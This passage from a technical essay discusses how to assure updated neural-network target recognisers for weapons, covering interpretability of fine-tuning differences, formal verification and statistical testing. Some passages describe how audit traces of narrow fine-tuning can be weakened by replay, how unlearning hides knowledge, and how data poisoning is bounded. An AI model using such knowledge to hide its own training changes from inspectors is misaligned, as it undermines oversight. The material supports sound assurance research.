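An inspector can sometimes learn what an update was about without any list of features. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote.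 With this addition, a model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a physicist with something that resembled a recipe.

To test how informative the differences were, another language model tried to guess the purpose of the training. With the differences and five questions to the two models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. It got the details mostly right in 30% of cases with the differences and 1% without them.

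The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. The training examples all share a theme, so the network can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time. To check this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the difference with the original model's. This worsened performance on the training texts in all three models they tested and improved it on unrelated texts in two of them. As a control, they made the same replacement along differences between patterns that the model itself produces, which had almost no effect. They chose these over random directions because later layers may ignore random ones.

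An update trained only on photographs of tanks covered in tyres would be narrow in this sense. An inspector could compare the approved and updated recognisers on pictures of empty fields and find which images most resemble the average difference. If those images showed tyres, the updated network might be representing tyres even in pictures that have none.

The method would be much less useful for updates made with replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the guessing model's average grade fell below the one for a broadly correct answer. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no trace. Moderately narrow training, including some on models that handle images as well as text, left weaker but partly detectable traces. Replay, the training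 method that best protects the recogniser's old knowledge, therefore probably also removes most of this evidence. An inspector who finds no trace has learned very little, but this isn't a reason to avoid replay, because the overfitting that leaves traces may itself be harmful.

### Features are not unique

All these comparisons would be easier to interpret if a network had one true list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders, with about 32,000 features each, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired features from one autoencoder with features from the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if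 the direction that detects it and the direction that reconstructs it were both matched to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. After seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were not noise. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and a description of it predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other autoencoder responded loosely to punctuation and short words.

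An inspector might therefore find an "ambulance" feature in the approved recogniser and none in the updated one, only because the second autoencoder started from different initial values. The opposite mistake is also possible. Training several autoencoders on the approved version would at least show which features recur often enough to be worth checking. Rare features may not recur, since those that activated least often were the least likely to be shared between autoencoders, and a military camera seldom films ambulances.

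Paulo and Belrose found better agreement in autoencoders that penalise activity than in those that keep only the strongest features. Earlier work on smaller autoencoders of the first kind had found that over 90% of features were shared. Agreement also improved with more training but worsened with longer lists of features. In crosscoders, however, the penalty causes false "new" features, and the variant that avoids them may not give the same list twice. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates in its subtitle that the problem persists, since functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

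Some ambiguity comes from the data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-like account of deep learning theory, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every tank in the data has a visible gun and visible tracks, an autoencoder may find a single "gun and tracks" feature. If tyres then hid a tank's gun but not its tracks, the inspector would have no feature for the tracks alone.

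*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which faulty statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding to pictures of people. Inspectors can guard against such false findings by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the recogniser. If that also yields a convincing "tank" feature, the original finding is weak evidence of what training produced.

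The tools are still useful, and Paulo and Belrose themselves call the features a useful decomposition. Two different sets of features can both be accurate, just as two accurate maps can divide a country into different regions. But because the features are not unique, a certificate should not rest on comparing two lists of them.

### Reading single neurons

If lists from a second network are unreliable, inspectors could examine the neurons directly instead. Two inspectors who look at neuron 512 are looking at the same thing. An update that starts from the approved weights also keeps the numbering, so they can compare neuron 512 before and after the update without training anything.

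*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects much of the case for the old objection that neurons are unreadable, including evidence Cammarata helped to produce. A famous example of an unreadable neuron, from a vision network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had also found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata retrained it on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to its design, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable.

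Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata notes that these shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, reached a compatible conclusion by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model responds to inputs that look unrelated, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from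 Goodfire, found that short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with random text as the comparison. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

The vision result is probably the most encouraging in the field for anyone who has to inspect a recogniser. It also suggests that a buyer could demand a design whose neurons are known to be readable. But a readable neuron can still represent too broad a concept to be useful. In Cammarata's smaller vision networks, neurons covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A recogniser small enough for a cheap drone might have a clear neuron for "large vehicle", which would not help an inspector who wants to know whether it distinguishes tanks from buses.

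Cammarata also describes how neurons extend to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A tank neuron could extend in the same way during an update, from tanks to tanks with tyres and then to anything covered in tyres. Each step would look reasonable, and the inspector's old label, "tank", would still seem to fit the strongest examples.

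Comparing neurons across versions has begun to work in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also found that most of the methods it examined for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Developers who retrain a recogniser to stop associating roof pipes with tanks should therefore check for the association inside the network, because it may return under conditions they did not test.

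Individually readable neurons also don't make a whole decision readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert parts of their model while increasing its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 language models. As models in the Gemma 3 family got larger, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A vision network for vehicles may need far fewer, though nobody seems to have published the count for one.

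### "The tank feature is still there"

In the best case, the inspector finds the recogniser's tubes, tracks and windows in the updated version, and interventions confirm that it still uses the windows. The inspector would naturally conclude that the weapon can still tell tanks from buses.

The conclusion does not follow, because the label depends on the combined effect of all the features. If an update raises the weight on tubes from 2 to 4 so that disguised tanks score above the threshold, the bus in rubble now scores 2.3 and the weapon labels it a tank. Removing the windows signal still raises the score by 1.5, as it did in the approved version, so a check on windows alone would find nothing wrong. To catch this error by checking features, the inspector has to measure the effect of every feature and add the effects up for this particular bus. It is easier to run the network on a photograph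 of the bus.

The check can also fail because the list is incomplete. Suppose the update keeps all three old weights and adds a fourth signal, for tyres, with a weight of 2. A disguised tank that produces 0.9 for tyres now scores 3.05 instead of 1.25. Everything the inspectors approved is still present and used as before, but the update also raises the score of a truck carrying a load of tyres from 1.0 to 2.8.

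An inspector could rule this out only with a complete inventory of everything that influences the score. No current tool provides one. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, for example, left some behaviour unaccounted for. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards uses that can help safety work sooner. A small recogniser might be easier to inventory than a large language model, but an assessor should ask for evidence that someone has done it.

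The opposite finding is more informative. If a refitted probe can no longer find windows in any layer, or if removing them no longer changes any bus's score, the network has probably lost something it relied on, and the assessor has good reason to hold back the update. A missing entry in an autoencoder's list is weaker evidence, for the reasons Paulo and Belrose give.

Inspection also helps testers think of new tests. The images they prepared before the update are unlikely to include trucks loaded with tyres. An inspector who notices a new tyre feature, even in an incomplete list of features, can have someone photograph such trucks and run the pictures through both versions of the network the same day.

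## Proving properties of a network that changes

A photograph of a truck loaded with tyres tests the recogniser on one image. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the network must do for every input in the set:

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad N(x) \in Y$$

Here $N$ is the network, $X$ the set of inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier tries to prove the statement or find an input that violates it.

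### Bounds, splits and counterexamples

The verifier cannot try every input, so it goes layer by layer, calculating for each unit a range that contains every value the unit could take. For example, a small network might have an input $x$ that lies between −1 and 1. Unit $a$ outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit $b$ outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Both are ReLUs, a very common kind of unit that replaces negative values with 0. The network adds $a$ and $b$, and under the specification the sum must never exceed 1.5.

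Both units range from 0 to 1, so the first bound on the sum is 2, which is above the limit of 1.5. The bound is loose because $a$ and $b$ can't both be 1 for the same input, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least 0, then $b$ is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, then $a$ is 0 and the sum is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, which completes the proof. If the limit were 0.8, the verifier would return a counterexample such as $x = 0.9$.

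Most leading verifiers work this way, which is called branch and bound. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one is faster but may give no answer. Complete verification can take too long because a network with $n$ ReLUs can need up to $2^n$ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so finishing in practice depends on finding the few splits that matter.

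### From ACAS Xu to image classifiers

The best-known early case of proving properties of a neural network is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original lookup table needed over 2 GB of memory, so developers tried replacing it with 45 small networks that fit into 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad advisory between the tested points.

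In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. They proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. These proofs took just under eight hours in total. Checking another property took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from the lookup table, a fault they expected retraining to correct. They proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

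Verifiers have become much better since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for that network, which involved changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track.

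The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 weights each, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Each property said that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range would not change the label. The benchmark excluded easy cases, so this result understates what the tool can do. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark also excluded most cases with known counterexamples, so it would be unlikely to expose a faulty proof.

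Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. A ministry that insists on provable robustness might therefore buy a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

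Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers marked one answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They recorded no such errors for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. If capable verifiers now take so little effort to build, an assessor could reasonably run two independent ones and investigate any disagreement. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

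Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. Shin found that the same 8-bit file can give different outputs on different chips, so a proof that succeeds by a very small margin may not hold on the weapon's own processor.

### Why an update voids the proof

Every range in a proof depends on the weights, so someone has to calculate the ranges again when the weights change. In the small network, suppose retraining makes the last step add $1.6a$ and $b$ instead of $a$ and $b$. At $x = 1$ the output is now 1.6, so the specification is false. If the new weight is 1.2, the specification is still true, but the old proof does not show this, because it contains the claim that the sum is at most 1 when $x$ is positive.

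A proof with a comfortable margin can survive a small change. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, proved this for updates that alter only the last layer. The old set of cases still works if

$$\lVert E \rVert \le \frac{m}{\lVert c \rVert \, \eta}$$

where $E$ is the change in the last layer's weights, $m$ is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, $\eta$ is the largest activity that can reach that layer, and $c$ describes how the specification combines the outputs. The size of $E$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the small network, $m$ is 0.5 and the other two quantities are 1, so the two last weights can change by a combined 0.5. A rise from 1 to 1.2 is within this limit and a rise to 1.6 is not.

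Retraining normally alters many layers, which this theorem does not cover. For example, retraining the ACAS Xu network to correct the fault in one property would have voided any proofs that Katz and colleagues already had for its other properties.

### Reusing parts of the old proof

Most of a verifier's work is finding which splits help. Ugare and colleagues built a tool, IVAN, that records these splits and reuses them to verify the updated network, dropping those that helped little and favouring those that helped most. In the paper's small worked example, IVAN calculates bounds three times, while a verifier starting afresh does so nine times. Because IVAN recalculates the bounds with the new weights, its answer is as reliable as a fresh proof.

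On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof for small image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. The largest speed-up was a factor of 43, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. In these tests, the networks were updated by converting their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which changes each weight only slightly. When every weight was changed at random by 2%, the average speed-up was between 1.3 and 2.0. At 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2% change alters a network more than practical updates such as fine-tuning do, but they did not time IVAN on a network retrained for a new kind of target.

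A speed-up of two to four times would help an assessor who has one night to approve an update, but it would not help much with a network that is far too large to verify. Incremental verification also needs the old and new networks to have the same architecture and similar weights, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). If developers discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, the old proof is probably useless.

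Two related methods reuse earlier verification work when the weights stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) answers a series of similar questions about one network up to 1.9 times faster by storing combinations of cases already found to be impossible. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) covers a network whose range of permitted inputs widens. In its example, the old proof works as long as one unit stays below 12. With the wider inputs, the unit can reach only 6.2, so the rest of the proof still applies. This second method would suit a weapon with frozen weights that an army wants to use in new conditions.

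Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, go further and use the old proof to guide the retraining. They attach to each proved property a certificate that gives a range for every unit in the network. For one ACAS Xu network, the output layer's ranges put the first advisory's score at 1.75 or less and the third's at 2.04 or more. In their version the network issues the advisory with the highest score, so it can never issue the first. An outsider can check such a certificate one layer at a time without repeating the search.

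During retraining, Pham and Sun add a few examples sampled from the inputs that each certificate covers, and penalise changes that would break its ranges. After each pass through the data, they check the certificates. If one has failed, they loosen its ranges where the proof allows this, or adjust the weights until it holds again. Their method preserved every verified property in all their tests, whereas ordinary continual learning often lost some. But the networks were small. One had three hidden layers of ten units and 25 properties to preserve.

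### Safe regions of weights

A different approach is to prove in advance that the property holds for a whole region of weights, and then keep every update inside that region.

In a simple example, a network with a single weight $\theta$ computes $f(x) = \theta x - 1$, and its output must be non-negative for every $x$ from 2 to 3. With a positive weight, the lowest output is $2\theta - 1$, at $x = 2$, so the requirement holds whenever $\theta$ is at least 0.5. If the approved weight is 0.6 and training on new data lowers it to 0.4, the output at $x = 2$ would be −0.2, which breaks the requirement. A final step in the update therefore raises the weight to 0.5, the nearest safe value, where the lowest output is 0. The updated network needs no new proof because the original one covers every weight of at least 0.5.

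This limit is absolute, unlike EWC's penalty, which provides no proof, but it needs a margin for rounding. With the 8-bit values permitted earlier for the toy recogniser, 0.5 rounds to 0.496, which puts the lowest output just below 0.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this for larger networks by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit, which together form a box. They check the box by calculating ranges layer by layer, as a verifier does, but they hold the input fixed and let the weights vary. An optimiser then enlarges the box for as long as the worst network in it still meets the requirement. Developers can then use any training method, provided that they finish by moving any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced an earlier version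 of the idea, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found less stable and less flexible.

Suppose engineers freeze everything in the vehicle recogniser except the weights on tubes and tracks. They require two vehicles to score below the threshold of 2: the truck with the shadowed underside, and the bus with a pipe on its roof and most of its curtains drawn. One valid box lets the weight on tubes range from 2 to 3.6 and the weight on tracks from 1.5 to 2.6. Each vehicle scores highest, at 1.98, when both weights are at their upper limits.

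The hasty update that raised the weight on tracks to 3.2 would now stop at 2.6. The truck scores 1.66 and is safe, but the disguised tank scores only 1.8, so the weapon still misses it. If training continues inside the box, the weights can reach 3.5 for tubes and 2 for tracks, which gives the disguised tank a score of 2.1. The box guarantees only the protected behavior, not success on the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge this. A frozen network is a safe region that contains one point, and they note that an update rule that never changes anything also meets their definition.

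Their experiments show how much the choice of box matters. In one test, a small network learned to recognise one pair of handwritten digits and then had to learn another. With the ordinary method of enlarging the box, accuracy on the second pair averaged 20%, and the optimiser had mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output. When the researchers used a sample of the second pair's images to choose which weights to leave free, average accuracy rose to 73%. Engineers would rarely have such a sample for a weapon, because they would need to know in advance how the enemy would change its tanks.

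The calculated ranges also become looser as a network gets deeper. The effects of small permitted changes in an early layer add up through the later ones, so the method tends to allow almost no change to the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last layer in their tests with larger models. That may be enough to reweight signals the recogniser already has, but perhaps not to learn a kind of camouflage it has no signal for.

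What they certify is average accuracy on the old task, estimated from a sample. To promise an error rate of at most $\delta$ with confidence $1 - \beta$, the worst network in the box must have an error rate on $N$ sample images of at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the correction is 1.5 percentage points. For a separate promise about ambulances based on 200 photographs, it is 10.7 points, so promising at most 15% errors would require a worst-case error rate of no more than 4.3% on the sample. The formula assumes that the images are a random sample of those the network will process in use. Assessors should also keep the images from whoever computes the box. A single average over all vehicles would take less work but could hide a failure on ambulances.

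### Every data stream the learner might meet

If a weapon learns in the field, its certificate has to hold whatever the weapon happens to film. Write its update rule as

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, d_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at time $t$ and $d_t$ for the data that arrive then. The network has to meet its specification at every step, for every possible sequence $d_1, d_2, d_3, \dots$ Nobody could test all these sequences, but a proof by induction can cover them. It needs a region $S$ for which three statements are true:

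- The approved weights are in $S$.
- Every network with weights in $S$ meets the specification.
- If $w$ is in $S$, then $U(w, d)$ is in $S$ for every possible $d$.

In the one-weight example, $S$ is every value from 0.5 upwards. Moving the weight back to 0.5 whenever it falls lower makes the third statement true, so no data, however misleading, can break the requirement. The third statement is about the update rule and has to be true of all data, so checking the weapon's current network can show only that today's weights are acceptable.

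The weights of a learning weapon soon stop matching any approved hash, but the limits on them stay fixed, so the developer can sign the limits instead. The inspector then has to confirm that the code enforcing the limits runs after every update. That code is far easier to examine than a network. Running averages and stored memories also need limits, and the proof has to cover those too. An enemy might still steer the weights to the least favourable corner of the box, where the truck and the bus both score 1.98. The proof allows for this, but any vehicle it does not cover could be at risk.

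Engineers who retrain a weapon between missions worry that the enemy has planted some of the battlefield data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives a method that assumes a limit on how an attacker can change the training data, then calculates lower and upper bounds on each weight that training could produce. If every network within those bounds is acceptable, no attack within the limit can succeed.

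Suppose training on clean data would leave $\theta$ at 0.6, and each planted example can lower it by at most 0.002. Thirty planted examples can lower it only to 0.54, which is safe. Sixty could lower it to 0.48, so the guarantee is lost. The real calculation is harder, because altering one step also changes the steps after it. Unlike a safe region, this kind of certificate covers only data close to a particular training set, and it depends on guessing how much of that set the enemy could have altered. That guess would be very hard for a weapon learning in the field, since the enemy can influence much of what its camera records.

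### No definition of a bus in pixels

Every method so far assumes that someone can write the specification. "Stay within this area" is easy to specify because a list of coordinates defines the area exactly, and a separate device can enforce the limit during use. The ACAS Xu properties could also be specified because the networks' inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

The requirement "Do not classify a civilian bus as a tank" has no such definition. An image for VGG-16 consists of 150,528 numbers. Nobody can write down which combinations of them show a civilian bus, which is why the recogniser has to be trained.

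The usual specification for an image network is much narrower. It takes one photograph, allows each pixel to change by a small amount and requires the label to stay the same. Proving this rules out some attacks that alter pixels slightly, but photographing the same bus from a few metres further along the road changes the pixels far more than the specification allows. A benchmark in the 2026 competition does cover camera movement, but its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. If the specification takes its label from the network instead of from a person, a proof can also confirm a mistake. If the network labels the bus with boarded-up windows as a tank, for example, the proof would show that it keeps doing so when the pixels change slightly.

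Some researchers use a second network to generate the images. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network produces a camera image from five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the verifier checks that another network estimates that distance correctly from the image. The winner settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. An engineer could similarly define a bus as anything the generator produces when set to "bus". This definition is exact, but the proof would then cover only the buses the generator can produce. If its training pictures included no buses with boarded-up windows, the proof probably wouldn't cover them.

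Experts can get even an exact specification wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory.

Partial specifications still exclude some failures. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Nobody can define the correct estimate for every set of sensor readings, so Collins instead specified that small disturbances should not change the estimate much, that the estimate should move in a consistent direction as certain readings change, and that readings in given ranges should produce estimates in given ranges. Seven tools settled all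 62 cases and agreed on 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a definite violation, and the tools found them without a complete definition of a good estimate.

The reply seems right, and it applies to weapons. Engineers could require that no slight change in brightness makes the network classify any of 5,000 stored bus photographs as a tank, or that a blank or saturated image never scores above the threshold. A verifier could prove such statements or find real faults, and a safe region might preserve some of the proven properties through later updates.

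But the toy recogniser shows that such a proof guarantees little about buses in general. The update to 3.5 for tubes and 2 for tracks lies inside the certified box, and both protected vehicles score below 2. The bus in rubble with some of its curtains drawn, which scored 0.7 in the approved version, now scores 2.1, so the weapon labels it a tank. The proof is still correct, because nobody had included that bus in the requirement. Including it would shrink the box but still leave an update that works. With 3 for tubes and 2.5 for tracks, the disguised tank scores 2.15 and the bus in rubble 1.9. But somebody would have to think of that bus before the engineers computed the box, and a supplier who describes a recogniser as "verified" should have to list which vehicles and which changes the proof covers.

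## What testing can and cannot establish

A proof covers only the vehicles that somebody thought to list, but testing can include buses nobody listed, because testers can draw images or staged encounters at random from the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Testing cannot provide certainty, however. A sample supports a claim only about how often the recogniser fails, and a strong claim requires many trials.

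### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the recogniser labels a civilian vehicle as a tank with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failures can reject any value of $p$ that would have made such a clean run unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%, then

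$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show with 95% confidence that the recogniser fails at most once in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. The 95% describes the procedure: a recogniser that really fails more often than the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. A single failure in the 30,000 weakens the claim to 1.6 in 10,000, and testers would need about 47,000 trials with one failure to get back to 1 in 10,000.

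Trials have to be counted separately for each kind of vehicle. If only 20 of 1,000 failure-free trials involved ambulances, the tests can't rule out a 14% failure rate on ambulances.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers take 20 photographs of each of 50 buses. If the photographs of one bus all pass or all fail together, the 1,000 photographs amount to 50 trials and support an upper limit on the failure rate no tighter than about 6%. Frames from one video are even less independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how an assessor can make cautious claims without being sure that the trials are independent.

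### A weekly update

Suppose engineers update the weapon every week, and testers run 1,000 trials on each version without seeing a failure. After a year they have 52,000 trials, which would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 if they had all been on one network. But each version is a different network with only 1,000 trials, so its limit is about 3 in 1,000 unless some of the evidence from earlier versions carries over.

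Passing 1,000 tests without a failure isn't good evidence that an update did no harm. If an update raises the recogniser's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the new version will still pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, compared with 90% for the old version.

The figure of 1,000 suits trials with real vehicles and aircraft. Testing with stored photographs is much cheaper, and a computer could run 30,000 of them through each new version overnight. That would be a fair test every week, provided the photographs are a random sample of what the weapon will see and developers have no access to them, as with the reference set.

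### Very high reliability

Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates than 1 in 10,000. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such rates by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

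Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One is to find and fix faults and extrapolate the falling failure rate. On data from a real program, the trend reached the required level only after 23 fixes, and the last of those faults would take 340,000 years of testing to appear. Another is to run three separately written programs and take the majority output. If each fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program, each run on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Two recognisers trained on the same photographs would probably have the same trouble recognising a boarded-up bus.

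Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate, but the failure rate of a weapon that learns in the field changes over time. They say in a footnote that a system like this would need still more testing, because testers would have to put it into a typical state for each moment of interest and test it there.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a clean run. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ clean hours is

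$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. If an assessor expects a million hours of failure-free operation after a test of only 1,000 hours, they must already have expected roughly that before the test.

They also point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. They report that in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. That evidence comes from ordinary software, where a programmer changes a few lines. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to be safer.

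How much this matters for weapons depends on how reliable someone wants to claim they are. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because caution about faults competes with protection from the enemy. They also cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can support a claim at that level, but a force whose weapons encounter 100,000 civilian vehicles in a campaign could still expect up to ten mistaken attacks.

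### Carrying old evidence across an update

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, comes close to requiring engineers to throw away 30,000 clean trials if they change the network, which looks wasteful. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) describe the standard as counting past use only if the system and the conditions were identical. They call this too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin a system and the old record is still relevant, if somewhat less so.

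In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and updates these probabilities afterwards. Few people can justify such detailed starting beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and then calculates the worst conclusion compatible with them.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new system that takes over from an old one. The assessor has a doubt $\alpha$ about whether the old system's failure probability was at most $p_A$, and a confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse than the old. Both beliefs hold together with probability at least $m = c - \alpha$. After $n$ clean tests, the expected failure probability of the new system is at most

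$$\max_{z \ge p_A} \; \frac{(1-m)\, z\,(1-z)^n + m\, p_A (1-p_A)^n}{(1-m)(1-z)^n + m\,(1-p_A)^n}$$

The calculation assigns all the remaining doubt to a single failure rate, $z$, chosen to make the result as pessimistic as possible. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, while a much lower one would matter less.

For the recogniser, suppose the assessor is 95% confident, after 30,000 clean trials, that the old version fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, and also 95% confident that this week's update made nothing worse. After 1,000 clean trials of the new version, the worst-case expected failure rate is 1.4 in 10,000. An assessor who ignored the old trials and started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would get about 10 in 10,000. The old trials therefore lower the estimate a lot, if the belief about the update is sound. With only 50% confidence in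 the update, the worst-case figure rises to 4.2 in 10,000.

The gain has limits. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Ten tests without a failure reduce the expected failure rate from 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. More tests can never bring it below 0.1%, because in the worst case the new system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands. This limit disappears if the assessor gives the old system some chance of being perfect, which may be reasonable for a simple shutdown circuit but is hardly reasonable for an image recogniser.

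They also warn that taking everything believed about the old system as the starting belief about the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. With the numbers from another of their examples, this approach gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million after 100,000 tests without a failure, while the conservative method gives 26 in a million.

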